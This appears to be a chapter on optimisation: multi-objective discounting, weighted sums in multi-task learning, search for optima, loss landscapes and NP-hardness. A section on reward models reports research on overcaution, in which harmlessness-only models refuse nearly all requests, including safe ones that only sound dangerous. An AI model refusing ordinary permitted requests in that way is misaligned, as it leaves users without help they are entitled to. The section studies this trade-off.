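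The proof first uses a theorem by Harsanyi, by which the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate values, with fixed weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>. It then uses consistency over time, which gives the combined preference its own discount factor γ. Two plans that begin with the same action may differ in value from tomorrow onwards by *d*<sub>1</sub> on one objective and *d*<sub>2</sub> on the other. Discounting each objective separately makes the difference in their combined value today *w*<sub>1</sub>γ<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>γ<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub>. Discounting the combination makes it γ(*w*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub>). The two expressions agree for all *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> only if γ<sub>1</sub>, γ<sub>2</sub> and γ are equal, in which case an ordinary weighted sum works.

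This is consistent with the positive result for scalar reward, because the sum violates temporal γ-indifference. A day's delay multiplies differences in work by 0.9 and differences in play by 0.5, so no single discount factor fits both.

Pitis fixes this by multiplying each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Another day of play followed by work is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the person keeps to the plan. Adding these weights to the state makes the reward Markovian again and requires storing only one extra number per objective.

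The drawback is that the first day's preferences govern all later days. Pitis thinks this is unfair when the later days belong to other people, such as future generations, and proposes letting old weights fade. He tests the idea on someone who gradually comes to value occasional play. With a fading factor of 0.9, the person plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every ten days. This schedule is worth 3.105 by the first day's standards, close to the maximum of 3.200.

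### Weighted sums in neural networks

Developers also use weighted sums when they train one neural network on several tasks. Each task has a *loss*, a measure of error, and training minimises the weighted total. Specialised methods instead use each task's *gradient*, the direction of change in the network that increases that loss fastest, and adjust the training steps when the gradients conflict.

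In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) asked whether weights can reach the whole Pareto front of a two-layer linear network, one of the simplest kinds. The tasks share one layer, and each has its own output. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its lowest possible loss at once. The front is then a single point, which any positive weights select. With fewer units, the tasks compete for them. For one shared unit, and for one unit fewer than the number of tasks, Hu and colleagues found that the achievable scores form several curved surfaces that cross. In their example with three tasks and one unit, the solution that treats the tasks most evenly lies in a valley where surfaces meet, and no weights select it, just as none select plan B.

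Experiments had seemed to point the other way. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate from English into two languages at once. They tried a range of weights and carefully tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. For French and Chinese, the results of all the specialised methods lay on the front already found with weighted sums. Xin and colleagues argue that some of the gains in earlier papers came from comparisons with poorly tuned weighted sums. Calculating a separate gradient for each task also slowed training from about 12 steps a second to 5. A model four times as deep, trained with ordinary weights for the same amount of time, did better on both languages.

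The two findings are compatible. Hu and colleagues prove that weights can miss good compromises, while Xin and colleagues show that the specialised methods of the time did not find any of these missed compromises in their tests. Even if every known method reaches the same front, it may not be the true one. In experiments on a different dataset, Hu and colleagues found balanced solutions that weighted sums missed. Network size also matters, because tasks compete less for capacity in a bigger network. Later work has accepted both points. *AutoScale* (2025) acknowledges the gaps but treats finding good weights efficiently as the main open problem, and proposes a way to find them within a single training run.

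Some trade-offs disappear with better weights. When Xin and colleagues paired French with Romanian, which had far fewer training examples, there was still a trade-off between the two languages' losses on the training data, but not on new sentences. Sampling the two languages at rates of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best results for both. The specialised methods stayed near equal weights and did markedly worse.

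### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Language-model developers face the same problem when they want a model to answer useful questions and refuse dangerous ones. Many first use people's choices between pairs of answers to fit a *reward model*, a function that scores each answer. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. A reward model fitted to both aims has to combine them into one score.

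Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families using HH-RLHF, a public dataset with separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. One of their tests, XSTest, includes requests that a model should refuse and others that may sound dangerous but that it should answer. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the reward models preferred the right response, with the mean of the two columns added.

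| Training data | Should refuse | Should answer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.67 | 5.76 | 52.2 |
| Helpfulness only | 11.51 | 91.36 | 51.4 |
| Both | 86.08 | 63.91 | 75.0 |

Tanwar and Atanasova stress that the mixed models often do worse than the specialists. On this test, though, the specialists do well on one half largely because they favour refusing, or answering, almost every request, and the mixed models are much better at telling the requests apart. The drawback of mixing is clearer on a test of refusing dangerous requests, where accuracy falls from 95.78 per cent for the harmlessness models to 41.56 per cent for the mixed ones. But across the 17 helpfulness tests, the mixed models average about 50 per cent and the helpfulness models about 51.

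The researchers also looked for the cause inside the models. About half of the neurons most active for one aim were also among the most active for the other. Switching off these shared neurons lowered the mixed models' scores by 10 percentage points on the harmlessness tests and 4.4 on the helpfulness tests, far more than switching off the neurons specific to either aim. Copying in the shared neurons' activity from the two kinds of specialist tended to push the mixed models in opposite directions on the harmlessness tests, but showed little pattern on the helpfulness tests. This looks like the competition for units that Hu and colleagues describe. If so, larger models might be less affected, but Tanwar and Atanasova did not test large ones.

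XSTest does not force a trade-off, since its two halves contain different requests and a good enough model could score 100 on both. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) attribute conflicts of this sort to the training data, in which most requests test only one aim. When they sampled answers to pure safety requests, over 30 per cent got the lowest helpfulness score, and drawing 64 answers per request instead of 16 did not help. Their method, MORA, rewrites such requests to include a second, complementary purpose. It then trains the model to prefer the most helpful safe answer to the least helpful unsafe one.

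Huang and colleagues compared MORA with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. With mixed safety and helpfulness data, DPO brought Llama-3 to 56.15 per cent harmless answers and a helpfulness win rate of 71.05 per cent. MORA reached 96.54 and 79.13 per cent. Because both scores rose, the DPO model cannot have been on the true Pareto front, and better data removed at least part of the apparent trade-off. In another experiment, which trained models for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness in turn, MORA also improved Mistral-7B on both measures. It made Llama-3 far more harmless, but Llama-3's helpfulness was 72.54 per cent, slightly below the 72.91 per cent with DPO. Harmlessness was measured on harmful requests and helpfulness on separate general requests, so the scores are weak evidence of how the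 models handle harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Better training steps can also help. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a method called RACO. It starts from the weighted sum of the gradients and looks for a nearby direction that does more for whichever objective would gain least. It then caps the correction so that an objective with a small weight cannot dominate. They trained Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on BeaverTails, a set of safety comparisons, and asked GPT-5.1 to judge the answers with harmlessness as the priority. Against two rival methods, RACO won 47 to 71 per cent of comparisons with equal weights, and 53 to 77 per cent with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness. Chen and colleagues also prove that RACO can settle only where the weighted sum of the losses is stationary, so it improves how training reaches a solution for the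 chosen weights, but someone must still choose them.

Other conflicts remain whatever the dataset or training method. If someone asks how to build a bomb, a model cannot both give working instructions and withhold them. Chen and colleagues' data on summaries of Reddit posts contains a milder conflict, between quality and brevity. In 60 per cent of 92,858 pairs, people judged the longer summary better, so a model choosing between the two cannot satisfy both objectives. It may, though, be able to write a third summary that is shorter and better than either.

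When aims unavoidably conflict, developers have to decide how much of one to give up. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) presents MOPO, a method that lets them do this by setting adjustable thresholds on all objectives but one, instead of weights. Agnihotri tested it on the language model phi-1.5 with several harmlessness thresholds. A single Markovian reward generally cannot express a goal with such thresholds, so the training method has to enforce them.

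## Searching for the best option: local and global optima

Once the food bank has chosen a single score, the software still has to find the alternative that scores highest. It cannot try every alternative when a setting can take any value in a range.

Suppose a van that leaves *x* hours after six in the morning can collect *f*(*x*) = 96*x* − 84*x*² + 28*x*³ − 3*x*⁴ crates of surplus food before lunch, for *x* between 0 and 5.

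| Departure | 6:00 | 7:00 | 8:00 | 9:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crates | 0 | 37 | 32 | 45 | 64 | 5 |

*Gradient ascent* calculates the slope at the current point and moves uphill, from *x* to *x* + η*f*′(*x*), where η is the step size. The slope here is −12(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 4). With a step size of 0.01, a search that starts at six o'clock (*x* = 0) moves to 0.96, then to 0.975, and settles at seven (*x* = 1) with 37 crates. A search that starts at nine (*x* = 3) moves to 3.24, then to 3.49, and settles at ten (*x* = 4) with 64. Seven is a local optimum, because leaving slightly earlier or later reduces the number of crates, and ten is the global optimum. The slope is also zero at eight (*x* = 2), so a search that starts there never moves, even though leaving slightly earlier or later would give more crates. *Gradient descent* moves downhill instead, to minimise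 quantities such as a network's loss.

### The cost of certainty

Anyone who can see the whole curve can pick ten o'clock, but a program usually has values only for the points it tests. When there are many settings, it can test very few of the possible combinations.

Suppose the score depends on *n* settings, each between 0 and 1, and its slope is at most *L*, meaning that the score changes by at most *Ld* if no setting changes by more than *d*. In the worst case, any method that only evaluates points needs about (*L*/2ε)<sup>*n*</sup> evaluations to guarantee a result within ε of the best. With *L* = 2 and ε = 0.01, that is 100 evaluations for one setting, 10,000 for two and 10<sup>20</sup> for ten. At a billion evaluations a second, 10<sup>20</sup> would take more than 3,000 years.

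Benning (2025), in *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization*, proves the bound by showing that a search can miss a peak. The proof divides the cube into cells with sides of 2ε/*L*, which makes (*L*/2ε)<sup>*n*</sup> cells, and supposes that every evaluation returns 0. If the method tries fewer points than there are cells, counting the point it returns, it leaves at least one cell unvisited. A peak in the middle of that cell can rise to a height of ε without exceeding the slope limit or changing the function outside the cell. The evaluations fit a flat function and one with this peak equally well, so the method cannot rule out the peak. Making the cells slightly larger pushes the error above ε.

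The same number of evaluations is also enough. Every point in a cell is within ε/*L* of the centre on each setting, so its score is at most ε higher than the centre's. A program that evaluates all the centres and returns the best therefore meets the guarantee, and in the worst case no adaptive method does noticeably better. Choosing points at random doesn't help either. If the peak is equally likely to be in any cell, a program that has visited half the cells has an even chance of having found it.

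Benning shows that knowing the slope barely helps, because the score and the slope can both be zero at every point tried. If the slope can change only gradually, the exponent falls from *n* to *n*/2, but the computation required still grows exponentially. *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (2020) concludes that reaching reasonable accuracy on problems with many variables is practically impossible without further assumptions.

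The most useful further assumption is convexity. A function is *convex* if a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph, and *concave* if such a line never runs above it. When maximising a concave function over a region without dents or holes, every local optimum is global, because if a better point existed, the score would rise from the first step along the straight line towards it. For minimising convex functions using only exact function values, *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (2026) proves a lower bound on the number of evaluations that grows nearly as the square of the number of variables. Doubling the variables roughly quadruples that bound, whereas with a hidden peak it raises the number of evaluations from 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>40</sup>.

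Gradient methods can also succeed without convexity if the slope is steep enough wherever the score is far from the best. The *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition* requires half the squared slope to be at least μ times the shortfall, for some positive μ. If the slope also changes at a rate of at most *L*, each step of a well-chosen size multiplies the shortfall by at most 1 − μ/*L*. With μ/*L* = 0.1, 44 steps remove at least 99 per cent of the shortfall, whatever the number of variables. The van problem fails the condition because at seven o'clock the slope is zero but the shortfall is 27 crates. Benning considers the condition implausible for machine learning because it makes every point with zero slope a global optimum.

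### Even a local optimum can be hard to find

Even a local optimum can be hard to find. In *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic Function*, Ahmadi and Zhang (2020) proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method always finds a local minimum of a quadratic function over a bounded region with linear limits, or even a point reasonably near one. Quadratic functions may multiply variables in pairs, and the linear limits could be budgets or van capacities. The proof settled a question that had been on a list of open problems since 1992.

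The proof encodes a known NP-hard problem, which is to decide whether a network contains *r* points with no links between them. For example, the points could be pantries, with a link between any two that clash because they need the same delivery slot. For two pantries and *r* = 2, the construction uses two variables that cannot be negative and whose sum cannot exceed a large limit. If the pantries clash, the function is ½(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)², whose only local minimum is at (0, 0). If they don't clash, it is ½*x*<sub>1</sub>² + ½*x*<sub>2</sub>² − 2*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, which is −1 at (1, 1) and keeps falling as both variables grow, so its local minima all lie where their sum reaches the limit. Knowing even roughly where a local minimum lies is therefore enough to tell whether the pantries clash, and the same construction works for hundreds of pantries.

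Two days later, a second paper by Ahmadi and Zhang, *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions* (2020), gave a more positive result for cubic functions, which may multiply up to three variables together. Without constraints, a computer can find a local minimum of a cubic, if it has one, by solving semidefinite programs, a kind of convex problem. Zhang had expected cubics to be intractable, according to Quanta Magazine's *Surprising Limits Discovered in Quest for Optimal Solutions*.

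A quadratic without constraints is also easy, so the contrast does not mean that cubics are simpler than quadratics. It helps that a cubic has at most one local minimum along any straight line, unless it is flat there, so its local minima cannot lie in separate valleys. A function of degree four can have separate valleys or peaks, as the van problem does, and from that degree onwards it is NP-hard to decide whether a local minimum exists.

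Gradient descent is used to find something weaker, a point where the next step improves the score by less than a chosen tolerance. In a bounded region such a point always exists, and a program can easily check whether a given point qualifies. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) shows that finding one is among the hardest problems in the class PPAD ∩ PLS, the overlap of two older classes.

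In a PLS problem, every option has a score and a rule that proposes a next option. The task is to find an option for which the proposed next option scores no better. One must exist because there are finitely many scores, so they cannot keep improving forever, but the chain of improvements may be too long to follow. A PPAD problem has a huge number of one-way paths that never branch or merge. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the end of any path, or another start. A solution must exist here too, but following the path to reach it may take far too long.

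Fearnley and colleagues proved that the problems gradient descent can solve on a bounded region are exactly those in both classes. Any such problem can be converted into a smooth function, and the points where gradient descent stops on that function give the answer. Babichenko and Rubinstein later used this result to show that finding an equilibrium among drivers who slow one another down, and who may randomise their choice of route, is one of the hardest problems in the overlap.

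Researchers believe that the overlap contains hard problems, because a method that quickly solved every problem in it could also quickly solve at least one of any two problems, one from PPAD and one from PLS. Problems in the overlap can be hard even with two variables, but only at extremely fine precision. In the van problem the scores run from 0 to 64 crates, so a search that stops when a step gains less than 0.01 crates takes at most 6,400 steps. Adding 20 decimal places to the tolerance multiplies that limit by 10<sup>20</sup>. At ordinary precision, gradient descent finds a stopping point quickly even with many variables, although in the van problem that point may be seven o'clock.

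### No free lunch

The results so far concern the difficulty of problems, whereas *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) compares search methods. The original version of the theorem averages performance over all possible functions from a finite set of alternatives to a finite set of scores. On this average, any two methods that have tried the same number of different alternatives perform equally well, by any measure that depends only on the scores found.

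The smallest useful case has three departure times, each scoring 0 or 1, which gives eight possible functions. Whichever time a search tries first, four functions give 1 there and four give 0. The search may use that result to choose its second time, but of the four functions that match the first result, two give 1 at the second time and two give 0. The results 00, 01, 10 and 11 therefore arise from two functions each. Every search that tries two different departure times finds a 1 in six of the eight functions, and its rule for choosing the times affects only which six.

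The general proof repeats this count. With *N* alternatives and *S* possible scores there are *S*<sup>*N*</sup> functions, and each new evaluation divides the functions that are still possible into *S* equal groups. After *m* evaluations, *S*<sup>*N*−*m*</sup> functions produce any given list of scores, whatever the search method. Across all *S*<sup>*N*</sup> functions, a program that always moves downhill therefore finds high scores as often as one that climbs.

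One can object, as with the food bank's roads, that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all functions. Suppose that the three times are in order and that the score changes at most once between the first and the last. This rules out 010 and 101. A search for a 1 now succeeds on five of the six remaining functions if it tries the first and last times, but on only four if it tries the first two.

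Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, prove that the theorem does not apply if the scores of neighbouring alternatives must differ by less than the gap between the best and worst scores. Some shuffle would break this limit by putting the best and worst side by side. They also count the classes that are closed under permutation. For three alternatives and two scores, 15 of the 255 possible classes are closed, and the share shrinks rapidly for larger problems. The argument about neighbours matters more than this count, because practical problems might fall into the rare closed classes.

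Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, raise a similar objection to the theorem's version for learning from labelled examples. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Data drawn uniformly at random almost always has no pattern to exploit, and at most one string of bits in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string. But real data compresses well. Goldblum and colleagues used neural networks to compress the labels of image collections and of tables from several fields, which let them reject the idea that the labels were random. Networks designed for images were also biased towards correct labels over random ones on data about airline delays, which has no spatial structure. Language models were biased towards simple number sequences even before training.

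This is good evidence that one learning method can suit many fields, but less direct evidence about search, because a simple function can still have many local optima, and a hidden peak has a short description once someone knows where it is.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert replies to objections of this kind that showing the distribution of problems to be non-uniform does not establish which method to use. Wolpert and Macready make the same point about track records. A food bank that picks a routing program because it won last month's comparison is assuming that next month's problems will resemble last month's. That is probably true of roads and pantries, but it depends on the food bank's work, and the test results alone do not prove it.

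The theorem also does not account for computing time, and it covers only methods that treat the function as a black box. According to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), no equivalent theorem holds for functions on the real numbers, except in a few extreme cases.

### What a designer can do

When possible, the best remedy is to rewrite the problem as a convex one. Suppose the food bank may mix plans and wants the largest product of food and evenness. The product is not concave, but its logarithm is, because it equals log(food) + log(evenness). Taking logarithms preserves the order of the alternatives, so the best mixture stays the same and a simple uphill search will find it.

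Other rewritings change the problem, for instance by dropping an awkward constraint, so the solution may not fit the original. Even a problem that is almost convex can be hard to solve. Ahmadi and Zhang note that finding the global minimum of a quadratic function under linear constraints is NP-hard in general, even if the function curves downward in only one direction.

If the problem stays non-convex, the designer can run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. In the van problem, a starting point before eight leads to seven o'clock and a later one leads to ten. A random starting point between six and eleven therefore fails with probability 0.4, and five independent ones all fail with probability 0.4<sup>5</sup>, about 1 per cent. But nobody knows this probability in advance. If only one starting point in a billion leads to the global optimum, a thousand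 restarts will almost certainly miss it.

Simulated annealing lets a single search escape a local optimum by sometimes accepting a worse option. It accepts a drop of *d* with probability *e*<sup>−*d*/*T*</sup>, where *T* is a "temperature" that falls during the search. If the van's departure can change by an hour at a time, going from seven to eight loses 5 crates. At a temperature of 5, the program accepts that move 37 per cent of the time, and from eight it can climb to ten. At a temperature of 1, it accepts the move less than 1 per cent of the time, so if the temperature falls too quickly, the program gets stuck at seven. Very slow cooling can guarantee the best option in the long run, but trying every option may be quicker.

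*Branch and bound* can show how good its result is, which restarts and annealing cannot. It divides the alternatives into groups, calculates a limit on the best score in each group, and discards any group whose limit is below a score already found. *An Efficient Global Optimization Algorithm with Adaptive Estimates* (2022) explains that knowing the maximum slope is enough to calculate these limits. In the van problem, the slope never exceeds 144 crates an hour, so departures within 11 minutes of seven can collect at most 37 + 144 × 11/60 = 63.4 crates. Once the program has found that leaving at ten collects 64 crates, it can discard all the departures in that group.

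The difference between the best score found and the highest remaining limit is a *certified gap*. Trying every minute from six to eleven takes 301 evaluations and certifies that no departure beats the best one found by more than 1.2 crates. Branch and bound usually needs fewer evaluations, because it stops searching regions that cannot contain a better option. In the worst case, the number of evaluations still grows exponentially with the number of variables. This holds even for the algorithm in *Constrained, Global Optimization of Functions with Lipschitz Continuous Gradients* (2020), which guarantees a near-optimum. Its worst-case number of evaluations depends on the tolerance in the same way as the known lower bound.

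A certificate is also reliable only if the slope limit behind it is correct. Someone who assumed a limit of 10 crates an hour and saw 5 crates at eleven would conclude that ten o'clock could yield at most 15.

Accepting a result that is good enough often takes the least effort. If the food bank tries 299 alternatives at random, the chance that at least one is in the top 1 per cent is 1 − 0.99<sup>299</sup>, or 95 per cent, however many variables there are. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the top 1 per cent is defined by rank, and a high-ranking alternative can still score far below the best. If the function is zero everywhere except at one narrow peak, nearly all of the top 1 per cent scores zero. Rank may be a sensible standard for a delivery plan, where many alternatives are about equally good, but it would be a poor one for finding the only safe dose of a drug.

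### Why large neural networks train well

Developers routinely use variants of gradient descent to train networks with billions of adjustable parameters, although the worst-case bound implies that this should be hopeless. The hidden-peak argument assumes that the good region is tiny and that no other region gives any hint of where it is. Neither assumption seems to be true of large networks.

Part of the reason is that a network has many equally good settings. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so a layer of 17 units has 17!, or more than 350 trillion, equivalent orderings. Bad stopping points also tend to have some direction that leads further down. A local minimum cannot curve downwards in any direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, a point with 100 directions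 would have one chance in 2<sup>100</sup> of curving up in all of them. Almost all the other points would be *saddle points*, from which some directions lead down and others lead up. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, caution that more careful versions of this argument borrow assumptions from the physics of disordered magnets that nobody has verified for practical networks.

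Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, measured how extra units affect the search for the global minimum. They trained a "student" network to match the outputs of a "teacher" network with 17 units. A student with at least 17 units can copy the teacher perfectly, so its global minimum is a loss of zero. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 random starts that reached this minimum and the percentage that ended in the most common traps. It omits other outcomes.

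| Student's units | Global minimum | 1 reversed unit | 2 reversed | 3 reversed | 4 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 13.09 | 27.52 | 29.05 | 18.94 | 7.55 |
| 18 | 59.29 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 10.83 | 8.99 |
| 19 | 99.63 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.00 |

In a trap, some of the student's units point the opposite way from the teacher's, and the others adjust to offset the error. Turning a reversed unit slightly towards the teacher's direction then increases the total error. Adding a unit to the student can create a way to lower the error that the smaller network lacked. One extra unit removed all the traps with a single reversed unit, but some traps with two or more remained.

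The experiment is artificial, with random inputs and unlimited data, and the success rate depends on the training procedure. In a separate comparison with 19 units, ordinary gradient descent reached the global minimum from 77.50 per cent of starts, and a version that also trained the output layer did so from 99.48 per cent. Still, the experiment shows that modest extra capacity can change a search from usually failing to usually succeeding.

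The low-loss regions of large networks also tend to be connected. Researchers have repeatedly found paths between the parameters of two separately trained networks along which the loss stays low. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) extends this finding from image classifiers to generative models and to contrastive models, which learn by comparing examples. Huang and Deng cite a proof by Nguyen that, in sufficiently large networks of a common type, all the parameter settings with a loss below any given value form one connected region. Real networks may not be large enough for the proof to apply, and *Model Merging* (2026) warns that an earlier result of this kind is not a general theorem for arbitrary deep networks.

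Benning reports that in networks with one hidden layer, the local minima are isolated points, which seems to conflict with the existence of connected valleys. But this result covers only parameter settings whose behaviour no smaller network could reproduce. The connected valleys depend on redundancy, which large networks have plenty of.

The explanation is fuller for extremely wide networks. Training barely changes any single parameter in them, so their outputs depend almost linearly on the changes and the problem becomes nearly convex. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the kind of theorem this allows, in which a wide enough network reaches zero training error if its initial responses to the training examples are sufficiently distinct and stay stable. Huang and Deng point out that this theory leaves out how practical networks develop new internal features during training.

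The effect of step size is also hard to explain with existing theory. In one dimension, gradient ascent with step size η can settle at a peak only if the curvature there is below 2/η. For a step size of 0.04 this limit is 50, so a search in the van problem can settle at seven o'clock, where the curvature is 36, but not at ten, where it is 72. In neural networks, the curvature often rises to this limit during gradient descent and then stays close to it. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) says that much of training happens near the limit, where the usual smooth approximations fail. The paper derives a better approximation, but only for a limiting case in which one part of the loss becomes vanishingly small.

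None of this guarantees that a particular network will reach a global minimum. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) notes that proofs of "no bad minima" depend on their assumptions and cites work showing that some practical problems do have poor local minima.

A low training loss also does not guarantee good performance on new data. Large networks can fit even random labels perfectly, and such a fit is useless for new cases. Many researchers have treated flat minima, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss, as a possible sign of good performance on new data. Random noise in training tends to favour such minima. But Huang and Deng explain that rescaling a network's parameters can change how flat a minimum looks without changing the network's outputs. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) also gives counterexamples in which sharper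 minima perform well on new data.

### Telling a stuck search from a finished one

A search that has stopped improving may be at a global optimum, a local optimum or a saddle point, or it may only be moving very slowly. A slope of zero does not distinguish between them, as the van problem shows at seven, eight and ten o'clock. Checking the curvature can help, because a point where the curve bends upwards, as it does at eight, cannot be a maximum. But this test can be inconclusive where the curvature is zero. Both *x*⁴ and −*x*⁴ have zero slope and zero curvature at *x* = 0, which is a minimum of the first and a maximum of the second. With many variables, such cases can be very hard to resolve, and even checking whether a given point is a local minimum is NP-hard for polynomials of degree four.

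A practical test of whether a search has reached a stable optimum is to make a small random change to the settings and let the search continue. Huang and colleagues did this with networks that had become stuck. With 17 units, the search returned to the same point. After they added a unit, the same points became unstable, and a small change was enough for the search to move away. A search that moves away was therefore not at a stable optimum, but one that returns may be at either a local or a global optimum.

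Restarts help with that distinction, provided the designer looks at the best result rather than the most common one. Among runs with 17-unit networks, the largest group, 29.05 per cent, ended with two reversed units, and only 13.09 per cent reached the global minimum. The final losses clustered at a few separate levels, so a designer can tell that every run above the lowest level is stuck or unfinished, though even the lowest level may not be the global minimum.

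Conversely, a long plateau can make a search look finished when it is not. In some of the same experiments, training slowed so much near saddle points that runs had not settled after 12 million steps. Changing the step size or the method may show that further improvement was possible.

We need a bound from outside the search to know that it has found the best option. The student networks had one, since their loss could not fall below zero. The food bank can often find one too. If a van holds 70 crates and the best schedule found so far collects 64, another schedule could collect at most 6 more. The staff can then decide whether that possible gain is worth another night of computing.

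## When there are too many combinations to check

A van can leave at any time within a range, but its route is an order of stops, so the number of possible routes is finite.

### Counting the routes

Suppose the van visits *n* places, counting the food bank, and ends where it began. There are *n* − 1 choices for the first stop, *n* − 2 for the second and so on, which makes (*n* − 1)! orders. If every road is equally long in both directions, a route and its reverse have the same length, so there are only (*n* − 1)!/2 different routes to check. The table is based on a computer that performs a billion steps a second and, optimistically, checks a whole route in one step.

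| Places | Routes | Time to check them all | Held–Karp steps | Held–Karp time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | under a millisecond | 10<sup>5</sup> | under a millisecond |
| 20 | 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 2 years | 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 0.4 seconds |
| 30 | 4 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> years | 10<sup>12</sup> | 16 minutes |
| 40 | 10<sup>46</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> years | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 20 days |

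The last two columns describe a method that Richard Bellman and, separately, Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962. Suppose the van has visited pantries P, Q and R and is now at R. It may have driven P–Q–R or Q–P–R, but the best way to finish from R is the same in both cases. The program can therefore keep the shorter beginning and discard every route that starts with the longer one. Let *D*(*S*, *j*) be the length of the shortest path that leaves the food bank, visits all the stops in the set *S* and ends at stop *j*, and let *d*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between two stops. Then

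*D*(*S*, *j*) = the smallest value of *D*(*S* without *j*, *i*) + *d*(*i*, *j*) over all other stops *i* in *S*

The program works up from sets of one stop to the full set and then adds the drive home. There are about 2<sup>*n*</sup> sets, each with up to *n* possible last stops, and for each last stop the program compares up to *n* earlier stops, so it takes roughly *n*²2<sup>*n*</sup> steps.

This is an enormous saving, but each extra place still roughly doubles the work. With 60 places, the method would take about 130,000 years, and a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more places in the same time. Memory is also a problem, because with 30 places the program has to store about 30 billion path lengths.

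### P, NP and NP-hard problems

A problem is in *P* if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Doubling *n* multiplies *n*³ by 8 but squares 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. For example, "Is there a route of at most 80 kilometres?" is in NP because a computer can check a proposed route by adding up the distances. Nobody knows a comparably short way to show that no such route exists. This is why software can often find the food bank a good route long before it can prove that no route is better.

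Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether the reverse is true. A fast method for even one NP-hard problem would show that it is, because it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, a researcher translates a known NP-hard problem into it. Karp showed in 1972 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a round trip on a given road network can visit every place exactly once. This problem can be translated into van routing by setting the distance between two places to 1 if a road joins them directly and to 2 if not. A tour of *n* places has *n* legs, so its length is *n* if every leg follows a direct road and at least *n* + 1 otherwise. The translation is quick, since 20 places have only 190 pairs, so a program that could quickly find the shortest tour could also quickly solve Karp's problem.

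Researchers sometimes reverse this argument and translate van routing into a hard problem. This does not show that van routing is hard, because an easy problem can also be written as a special case of a hard one.

NP-hardness concerns methods that must give the exact answer for every possible input, so a particular case, such as this week's deliveries, may still be easy. If all the pantries lie along one road, the van can drive to one end and then to the other, and no route is shorter. Particular cases of other NP-hard problems may also be easy, including computing the Kemeny ranking, one way of combining voters' rankings.

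### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P ≠ NP, exact methods might take only slightly longer than polynomial time. To prove more specific limits, many researchers relied on a stronger assumption about a problem called *3-SAT*. It consists of *n* yes-or-no decisions and a list of conditions. Each condition names three choices and requires at least one of them. One condition for the food bank might be "van 1 goes north, or the milk goes in van 2, or the church gets no delivery". The question is whether some set of choices meets every condition.

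Checking every combination of *n* yes-or-no decisions against a set of conditions takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. In *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the mathematician John D. Cook (2026) describes a method from 1985 that takes about 1.618<sup>*n*</sup> steps, multiplied by the length of the conditions. For 100 decisions, this reduces the exponential factor from about 10<sup>30</sup> to about 8 × 10<sup>20</sup>. A fast method exists if each condition names only two decisions.

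The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, would limit such improvements. It states that for some constant *c* > 0, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps in the worst case. ETH implies that P ≠ NP, but it is a stronger claim. If the fastest method took 2<sup>√*n*</sup> steps, for example, 3-SAT would have no polynomial method, but ETH would still be false.

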